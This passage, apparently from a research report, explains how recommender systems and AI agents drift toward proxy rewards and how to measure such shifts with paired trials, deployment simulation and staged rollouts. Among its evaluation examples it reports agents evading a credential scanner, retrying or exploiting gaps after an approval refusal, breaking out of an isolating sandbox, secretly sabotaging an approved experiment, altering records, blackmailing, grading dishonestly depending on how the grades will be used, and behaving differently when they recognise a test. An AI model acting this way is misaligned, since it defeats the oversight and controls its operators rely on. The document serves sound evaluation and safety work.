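Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the *Post* made it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight. Weekly usage figures from a 2020 document support this objection, with 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At five points each, "angry" would have contributed about 2 billion points a week and "love" 55 billion. Angry reactions could still have decided the ranking of individual posts, because they were concentrated on certain kinds of content.

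Pew Research Center studied 360,173 Facebook posts by members of Congress from February 2016 to July 2017 and found that "angry" reactions rose by 385% and "love" reactions by 169%. This growth also does not show that the ranking made people angrier, because the period includes a presidential election and began before Facebook gave the reactions extra weight.

Live video is Facebook's closest parallel to the streams in the example above. To encourage people to broadcast, Facebook gave live video up to 600 times the normal weight. According to an internal document, this helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook lowered the maximum to 60 times after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. The new format did give the recommender another option, but Facebook had deliberately weighted the ranking in its favor, so the problem was mainly an incorrect reward.

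Other corrections failed because scores had no upper limit. Facebook demoted suspect posts by halving their scores. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as high as a billion, and half that still put a post at the top of the feed.

### "Meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the internal points for "meaningful social interactions":

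| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

A post that started a quarrel and drew 10 significant comments scored the same as a family photo with 300 likes. Further multipliers then applied, depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

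Zuckerberg said the change would improve users' well-being. According to internal documents, Facebook was also worried that comments and original posts were declining. The company built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note quoted by CNN Business. A spokeswoman replied that Facebook had tested several versions before launch and had already considered likes, comments and shares.

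The change largely worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as the company had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

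Publishers and political parties also adapted. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that a divisive post about white people had received 16,000 comments while the company's videos and self-care articles struggled to find an audience. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Both sources depended on the feed for their reach, and Hagey and Horwitz note that BuzzFeed had a financial interest. But Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions and heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

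A test on a small share of users could easily miss this effect because it was delayed. A party won't rewrite its posts for a ranking that reaches 1% of its audience, but it may once the ranking reaches everyone. Commenting therefore became a worse sign of a worthwhile conversation after Facebook began rewarding it heavily.

AI-generated posts could speed up this adaptation. A publisher could generate hundreds of versions of a post and keep the ones that start arguments, so a change that took a political party months might take days. A language model used for ranking could recognize a quarrel from its text, but if it were still rewarded for comments, it might only get better at finding quarrels. We can't tell from Facebook's experience from 2018 to 2020 how large either effect would be today.

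Facebook later traced part of the problem to a component that promoted posts likely to collect comments and shares as strangers passed them on. In early tests, reducing the component's influence for civic and health topics helped limit false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg would not extend it broadly if it noticeably reduced interactions, a measure that had counted quarrels and conversations alike.

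### Longer videos on Kuaishou

A recommender can drift toward a proxy even if nobody adds a format or signal. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, ranked videos partly by predicted watch time. A longer video gives people more time to watch, so it can rank above a shorter one that they like better. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), Zhan, Pei and colleagues confirmed the link between length and watch time with more than 20 billion samples. They also found that the app increasingly favored long videos over 11 months. They attribute this trend to a feedback loop in which long videos get more exposure, supply more of the training data, and then get even more exposure.

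The 11-month chart has no control group, and uploaders may also have made more long videos during that time. But *DVR* (2022) found that several models trained to predict watch time exaggerated the advantage of long videos in their data, which supports the explanation.

Zhan and colleagues address this by comparing each video with others of similar length. Their method divides videos into equal-sized groups by length, predicts how a view's watch time will rank within its group, and converts that rank into seconds. They report that it improved predictions and increased viewing on Kuaishou, which adopted it for the whole app.

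However, more accurate predictions don't make watch time a better goal. Suppose a user would watch a one-minute video for 55 seconds, longer than 90% of views in its group, and a five-minute video for 100 seconds, which is only average for its group. Even if the method predicts both times perfectly, an app that ranks by seconds will recommend the five-minute video. Ranking by position within each group would put the one-minute video first, but the goal would then no longer be watch time itself.

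It is also hard to tell from watch time how much people liked a short video. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) notes that earlier corrections treat every fully watched video as equally interesting, even though users' explicit feedback on such videos varies. Its model estimates how long someone would have kept watching if the video had been long enough. This estimate is useful for an app that has hosted only 15-second clips and is about to allow 10-minute videos, because nearly everyone who liked a clip will have watched it to the end.

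### Switching off autoplay

Autoplay separates two features that used to go together: an episode playing and the viewer choosing it. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer does something. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured autoplay's effect on 76 regular users in the US. For 10 to 17 days, half were randomly assigned to turn autoplay off and half to leave it on. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants supplied their Netflix viewing records, including those from the previous six months.

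Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17 minutes. The gap between episodes grew by about 24 seconds, but the time between sessions did not change. The pauses are far too short to account for the lost viewing directly, so the extra moment to decide probably led some people to stop.

The study was small, and participants knew which setting they had. It also excluded anyone who had already turned autoplay off, so the sample may have lacked the people who disliked it most. The study does not settle whether the extra 21 minutes were a loss to viewers. Participants, who did not know the results, disagreed about whether autoplay's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

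The autoplay experiment changed viewers' behavior but did not examine what Netflix's recommender learned from it. If a recommender counts an automatic play as a choice, autoplay will make a series look more popular than it is. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports another Netflix experiment, avoided a similar problem by counting only the first play of each session when it measured how much people relied on recommendations. About two months' worth of improvements to the algorithm raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21% compared with a control group. The effects held steady or grew during the test, so first-week results might have been too low.

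### What people click and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues directly compared users' reactions with their stated preferences. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first 10 tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the 10 most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then answered questions about both sets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

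The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 SD |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 SD |
| Tweet expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 SD |
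| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for political tweets, which a company would have missed if it had checked only the average.

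The study shows a gap between two features at one point in time, not a change caused by a new option. Twitter added no new option, and the researchers did not observe the ranking before and after a change. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same, so stated preference is a different proxy with its own faults.

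*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why engagement can diverge from what people value. The study compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts on X. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the ones that the ranking promoted tended not to (−0.15).

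Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies matched them much less closely, perhaps because people reply to posts they disagree with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement recorded, but X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. If all other reactions counted the same as a like, replies at that weight would make up about two thirds of the total weight. This explanation is tentative. The engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

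### Changing the users instead of the feed

A recommender can also raise its score by changing its users. If sports fans are easier to predict than other people, a system rewarded for accurate predictions scores higher when other people become sports fans or leave. Recommendations already influence people, so nobody has to add this option. Whether the system learns to use that influence depends partly on how engineers train it.

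In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this first in a simple game. An agent that cooperates loses half a point in the current round but gains one point in the next. The researchers trained agents to count only the current round, so the agents should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training they almost never did. But when the researchers trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, agents in large groups often learned to cooperate. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores when the selection took place, so the selection favored cooperation even though each agent's own training ignored the future.

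They then simulated a news site where showing people a topic increases their interest in it, and people return more often when they like the top article. Over 20 runs, the same selection process made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among systems more than 60% accurate, it caused more change at the same accuracy. Moving agents between copies of the environment, so that they could not benefit from their own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well on the news site.

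In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. Their simulated users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, so moving users toward those preferences increased later engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original preferences |
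|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the content had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The penalty largely corrected this but lowered engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though most companies would find it hard to accept.

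Both simulations have the influence built in. Krueger and colleagues say their readers change "by construction", and that the experiment tests only whether a training method increases the change. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they acknowledge that real preferences are more complicated. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

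Some evidence suggests that recommenders' influence on users is limited. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps after up to three months. The experiment could not detect slower effects that come through what people choose to post, and Facebook's 2018 change seems to have done much of its damage that way. The simulations are more useful for deciding what to monitor than for estimating how often real systems manipulate people. For example, a company that starts training its recommender on engagement over several months could check whether users' interests narrow compared with those of a group kept on the old system.

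### Which cases have a before-and-after comparison

Only the autoplay study combines random assignment with measurements from before the change, and it removed an option instead of adding one.

| Case | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012 | Signal: clicks to watch time | Before and after, without figures for a control group |
| Facebook, 2018 (Hagey and Horwitz) | Goal and weights | Internal tests and surveys; publishers' and parties' accounts |
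| Facebook, 2020 (Merrill and Oremus) | Weight of "angry" set to zero | Before and after, with other changes at about the same time |
| Facebook live video (Merrill and Oremus) | New format with a very high weight | Internal reports only |
| Kuaishou (Zhan and colleagues) | Continued learning from watch time | Before and after over 11 months, without a control group |
| Netflix autoplay (*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*) | Autoplay turned off | Before and after, with random assignment |
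| Twitter (Milli and colleagues) | Nothing | Two rankings for the same users at one time |
| X (Epstein and colleagues) | Nothing | Users' values and promoted posts at one time |
| Simulated news site (Krueger and colleagues) | Training method | Simulated runs with and without the change |
| Simulated preferences (Carroll and colleagues) | Planning ahead, with or without a penalty | Simulated users under each recommender |

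## How to measure a shift before and after release

Most of the recommender cases lack a comparison group, but a company that has not yet added its option can still plan one. The simplest method is a paired trial, in which the option is the only difference between the two conditions.

### Three versions of each task

Suppose the internet provider wants to know how the refund tool would affect its support assistant. It collects 400 complaints about faults that are hard to fix and runs each one three times with a simulated customer, once with no tools, once with an irrelevant tool that looks up shop opening hours, and once with the refund tool. It counts the chats in which the assistant tries to settle the complaint with money and leaves the fault in place. In every version, the assistant can write a request for a clerk to carry out, so it can propose a refund even without the refund tool.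 Otherwise the rate without tools would be zero by design, as it was for forbidden transfers in the simulated bank. The results below are invented.

| Version | Complaints settled with money, fault still there |
|---|---|
| No tools | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Shop-hours tool | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Refund tool | 60 of 400 (15%) |

The 2-point difference between no tools and the shop-hours tool is the effect of having any tool, which brings longer instructions, a different format and whatever habits the model learned when it trained with tools. The 9-point difference between the shop-hours tool and the refund tool is the effect of being able to issue refunds. If the provider hadn't tested the irrelevant shop-hours tool, it would have attributed all 11 points to refunds.

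The descriptions of the two tools should be about equally long, and neither should come with extra rules, because wording alone can change behavior a great deal. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. If only the refund version of the trial included a sentence about spending limits, that sentence could easily hide the tool's effect.

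Using the same complaints in each version also makes the result more precise. Say that 41 complaints went from repair to money when the refund tool replaced the shop-hours tool, and 5 went the other way. The difference is (41 − 5)/400 = 9 points, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(41 + 5 − 36²/400) / 400 ≈ 3.2 points

With a separate set of 400 complaints for each version, the margin would be 4.2 points. Some of the 46 changes are due to chance, because a language model can answer the same complaint differently each time. The provider can find out how many by running one version twice.

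Lynch and colleagues used a similar design to test whether models grade other models differently depending on how the grades will be used. The graders read 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction, and had to say whether it had complied. One version of the prompt said that transcripts marked non-compliant would be used to train future models out of such behavior. A second version said this about transcripts marked compliant, and a third stated no consequence. Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 85.6% of calls with the first version, 16.7% with the second and 27.8% with the third. The second version is a control, like the irrelevant tool, and shows that the model was responding to the consequence of its answer and not just to a mention of training.

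Each of these figures comes from 90 calls on only 18 transcripts, so it is a weaker guide to new transcripts than a figure from 90 different transcripts would be. A length limit had also cut off some of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, and raising the limit increased its measured error rate from 50.0% to 74.4%. Unfinished runs need their own column in the results, because counting them as good behavior would make a slow, undecided agent look safe.

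### Attempts and completions

For each run, the provider should record whether the option arose, whether the assistant noticed it, whether it attempted a forbidden action and whether the action took effect. The number of attempts depends on the assistant, but the number that succeed also depends on the controls. If an assistant attempts 20 violations in 100 runs and 5 succeed, the controls stopped 75% of attempts. That figure is meaningful only if both counts come from the same runs. The bank study pooled runs with and without blocking, which obscured the effect of the controls.

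Counting only completed actions can miss serious behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent whose commands kept hanging. It issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out, so a log of damage would have been empty.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Another agent in that account tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its problem, but a scanner detected a login credential in the command and blocked the command. The agent then split the credential into two pieces and joined them only when the program ran, to keep the scanner from detecting it. A record that follows each run from start to finish shows that the block led to a more evasive attempt, which separate totals of attempts and blocks would not show.

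Researchers can start a trial at the moment they want to study. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, one set of tasks began just after a second model had refused to approve a command. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in the approval system. Starting at the refusal gives many more informative runs than waiting for refusals to happen, but the measured rate applies only to runs that reach a refusal.

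### How many trials are enough

Suppose n trials produce no bad refunds. If the true rate were 3/n, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so 3/n is roughly the 95% upper bound on the rate. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. If the trials resemble ordinary use and the product is used a million times a day, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 bad refunds a day.

The table shows how easily a trial can miss a rare behavior. Its second and third rows use the forecast and actual rates of a GPT-5.4 behavior described below.

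| True rate | Chance that 300 trials find nothing | Chance that 10,000 trials find nothing | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost 0% | 300 |
| 35.2 per 100,000 | 90% | 3% | 8,500 |
| 1.7 per 100,000 | 99.5% | 84% | 176,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 30 million |

Trials that always present the temptation are more efficient. If a refund would be tempting in only one of every 1,000 uses, then 300 tempting cases without a bad refund give an upper estimate of about 10 bad refunds a day (1,000,000 uses a day × 0.001 × 0.01). But this calculation needs a good estimate of how often a refund would be tempting, and the trial cases have to be as tempting as the real ones.

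Comparing two versions takes more trials than finding a single case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, the provider needs about 200 separate complaints for each version. For a rise from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300.

Ruling out behavior that nobody has thought of is even harder. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds and that they would notice any kind that appeared at least 10 times. On those assumptions, they would very probably catch any kind that occurred more than 2.86 times per 100,000 replies. That rate would produce about 20 cases in the sample, twice the number needed, which allows for chance variation. A product with a million replies a day could still have up to 28 unnoticed cases of each kind daily.

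### Simulating a release with old conversations

Invented complaints may not resemble real ones, so OpenAI has developed a way to test new models on real conversations. Williams and colleagues call it *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
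3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the list.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real replies and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent, conversations with attached files and models that other companies run inside their own products. These exclusions probably removed much of the use in which models act through tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehavior. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

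The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual method, which tests models on deliberately difficult prompts, was correct in 7 (54%). The simulation had no advantage in the 14 cases with smaller changes, where it was correct 8 times and the usual method 9 times.

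Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a forecast of "no change from GPT-5.2" in only 11 of 20 categories, with no significant gain overall. It did better than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. A company adding a tool can't rely on a "no change" forecast, however, because the past rate of any behavior that needs the tool is zero.

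### The forecast that was 21 times too low

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

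The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, the use of the browser for arithmetic, which began with a faulty reward in training. It predicted that this would become much rarer, but the rate more than tripled. A company with a million replies a day would have expected 17 cases a day and had 352. The simulation's forecast for lying about tools, which also tripled, was within 5% of the actual rate. Before the release, no one could have told from the two forecasts alone which was more accurate.

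To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on conversations that real users had later had with GPT-5.4. Any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared these results with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to isolate the effect of using old conversations. The environment was the main cause of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold error. The researchers suspect the main problem was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software in the product, and they say they have since fixed it.

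A company can look for this kind of error before release by simulating its current model on that model's own conversations, since it already knows the real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes such a check for GPT-5.4 and acknowledges sometimes significant biases. Multiplying the new model's forecast by the known error would help only if the new model responds to the simulator's flaws in the same way as the current one. It is safer to run both models in the same simulator on the same conversations and compare the results, because some of the shared errors will cancel out.

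A simulation can reveal that a behavior exists and still be badly wrong about how often it will happen. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong in this way, but when the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, where the behavior first appeared, their automatic search found it.

### Simulating the tools

An agent's tools make a realistic simulation much harder. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and an untested agent with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, and provided the simulator with four aids:

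- the record of what happened in the original task, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, a third model was shown the real and the simulated ending of a task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when it had all of them. In simulations of GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones. This result is more important because a simulation can look real and still lead the agent to misbehave more or less often than the real environment does.

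The simulation may not stay realistic as models change. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with Astra, the judge chose the simulated ending 42.6% of the time. The comparison was still informative. Across 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both models had the same tasks and tools, so this is a paired trial of a new model. A paired trial of a new tool would keep the model and change the tools.

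The simulator's aids are least useful when the agent takes up a new option. The original record helps less once the agent takes a different path, as it must to use the new option, and the database contains no responses from a tool that did not yet exist. For the refund tool, somebody would have to decide how quickly payments arrive and how a customer with a broken connection reacts to a $30 refund. If they wrongly guess that customers usually object, refunds will be unrewarding for the simulated assistant, and the forecast will be too low.

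### What old conversations leave out

Past conversations cannot show how people use an option that the product didn't have. The provider could replay last month's chats with and without the refund tool, a worthwhile paired trial that would show how the assistant uses refunds when customers ask for repairs. But those customers wrote to an assistant that could not give refunds. Once it can, some will open by demanding money, and others will exaggerate small faults.

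Suppose 200 of every 10,000 old chats mention compensation, and the assistant gives a bad refund in 5% of those. A replay predicts 10 bad refunds per 10,000 chats. If users hear that mentioning compensation can get them a refund, and 2,000 of the next 10,000 chats mention it, there will be 100 bad refunds, even though the replay predicted the 5% rate correctly.

Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of "robustness to any step-changes in model affordances". Old conversations are less of a problem when the model's options stay much the same. They also ran their simulation on WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. That loss of accuracy is modest for data two or three years old, but people in 2023 were already asking chatbots for most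 of the things these categories cover, whereas the provider's old chats included no assistant that could spend money.

The best source of suitable conversations is therefore a small trial with real users who have the new option. The provider could then replay those conversations with each new version of the assistant.

### Extrapolating to rarer cases

A small trial may miss rare behavior even if its conversations are suitable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate what would happen with many more requests. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the hundredth try, so each request x has a probability p(x) of producing the bad behavior. Estimating p(x) for 1,000 requests reveals much more than seeing one harmless reply to each.

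The method converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For the riskiest requests, log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit the line to the 10 highest scores in the sample and extend it. The riskiest request among n has a share of about 1/n above it, so its forecast score is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

This means that log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Say that the riskiest of 100 chats leads to a bad refund once in 10,000 tries (p = 10⁻⁴) and the riskiest of 1,000 chats once in 1,000 tries (p = 10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 chats will lead to a bad refund in about 0.6% of tries (p = 10⁻²·²⁵), and the riskiest of 100,000 in about 2%.

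Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 requests to predict the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. They also tested whether different instructions would lead a model to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts were more accurate in these tests, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions and had no tools.

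A tenfold margin of error is wide, but an estimate that rough can still distinguish a risk of once a day from once a year. The bigger limitation for a new option is that the small and large samples came from the same source. Extrapolating from chats without a refund tool can't estimate the risk in chats with one. The method can extrapolate from a pilot of 1,000 refund chats to the first 100,000, provided customers keep asking for the same sorts of things.

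### Searching for scenarios

Researchers who search for scenarios don't try to make them representative. To find the failures they reported in summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues thought of situations in which an agent could do harm and wrote them up as simulated workplaces. An auditing agent called Petri then ran each scenario, and the researchers read the transcripts and revised the scenarios that looked promising. Once they had a clear case, they stopped changing the scenario, ran it 20 times for each model, and had another model classify the outcomes.

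In one scenario, an agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything covert, in 1 of 20 runs. But with 20 runs, Gemini's true rate in this scenario could be from about 34% to 74%, and a model that did nothing covert in its runs could have a true rate as high as 14%.

The larger uncertainty comes from the search, because the researchers had revised this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It may therefore exploit those models' weaknesses more than other models'. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models. The rates also don't show how often such a situation arises at work, which nobody has measured.

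A search like this is better at finding likely separations to add to a table than at estimating how often they occur. For example, it might find an assistant that splits a large refund into several small ones to stay below the approval limit. The provider can then build a paired trial around that behavior. The trial should use new scenarios, because a scenario that someone revised until it produced the behavior will overstate the rate.

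A search can also find failures in the opposite direction. In a scenario about a founder hiding a payment from investors, GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it refused, or used the founder's laptop without permission to warn the investors. A single harm score would combine failures that need different remedies, so evaluators should count each outcome separately.

### When the agent recognizes a test

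All of these methods except a trial with real users can give the wrong answer if the agent detects that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, and its blackmail rate in the 2025 blackmail test rose from 0% to about 7%.

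Standard tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behavior came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. Replaying real conversations removes most of these clues.

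It works less well for agents. In the simulated coding tasks in OpenAI's study of Astra, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after excluding every task in which either model showed such awareness, so stated awareness does not explain its better result. Unstated awareness might, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

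Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse. In the simulated hacking challenges, Astra often considered whether its targets were real. If it attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the test overstates the danger. The AI Security Institute has not determined whether this is the case and is running more experiments. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. This difference is too small to indicate an effect in either direction.

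A paired trial doesn't remove this problem, because the new tool may reveal the test. An assistant that suddenly has unlimited power to issue refunds has some reason to suspect one. The provider should therefore measure how often the assistant mentions testing in each version. If it does so in 2% of chats with the shop-hours tool and 20% with the refund tool, a low rate of bad refunds is not reassuring. Dropping the chats with such remarks only partly solves this, since the remaining chats may be those in which the assistant thought least about refunds.

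### Releasing the option in stages

Some shifts appear only in real use. In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI, the model was told to post the results of one task only to Slack, the company's internal chat, although the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that isolated it from the internet, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that barrier, so trying to finish the task and staying inside the barrier had occurred together until a model was persistent enough to get through.

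OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can halt them. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion after several weeks. The account describes no comparison group, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

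The support provider could give the refund tool to a random half of its chats. Both halves should run at the same time, because rates drift even when nobody changes the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior typically varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. They note that changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. Whatever the cause, if the provider compared March without the tool to April with it, it could mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the tool, or miss a real effect.

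Assigning individual chats to groups at random is the wrong method if users affect one another. Customers who hear about refunds from their neighbors will ask for them whichever group they are in. The company should then compare whole towns or countries, although it will have far fewer units.

The provider should measure success by automatically testing the line a day later, because a refund can lead a customer to say "solved" even if the line hasn't been repaired.

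One measurement at launch is not enough, because both the agent and its users may change their behavior later. The company should keep measuring on a schedule and start over whenever it changes the model, the model's instructions or another tool. Withholding the option from a small group for several months makes slow changes visible. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered only days 7 to 21 after release, which is too short to show how users adapt over a season.

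Before launch, the provider should also decide what result would make it withdraw the tool. Suppose it has 2,000 tempting chats a month, makes the tool available in half of them, and will accept bad refunds in 1% of those, or about 10 a month. If the true rate is 1%, there will be 16 or more bad refunds in about 5% of months by chance. If the provider withdraws the tool at 16, then in any one month it is unlikely to do so by mistake and has an 84% chance of catching a true rate of 2%.

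Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Over 12 monthly checks, the chance of reaching 16 at least once is about 45%, even if the true rate stays at 1%. Raising the threshold to 20 reduces this to about 4%. A true rate of 2% would then have only a 53% chance of triggering withdrawal in the first month, but a 90% chance within three months. The provider has to decide whether two more months of bad refunds would be worse than withdrawing a useful tool by mistake.

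The best time to make that choice is before anyone has seen the results, because afterward customers will like the refunds and a manager will have promised savings. Williams and colleagues, for example, publicly registered their categories, measurement period and scoring rule before GPT-5.4's release. The registration later let readers see that the team had revised its forecasts and that correcting a copying error had made its method look worse.

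When a harm cannot be undone, the provider should not wait for a set number of cases before withdrawing a tool. If the refund tool can also reveal customers' bank details, one confirmed leak should be enough. In the first stage, the provider could have the tool hold each refund until a clerk approves it, and count what the assistant attempts before any money moves.

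## How to prevent a shift by changing training or withholding the option

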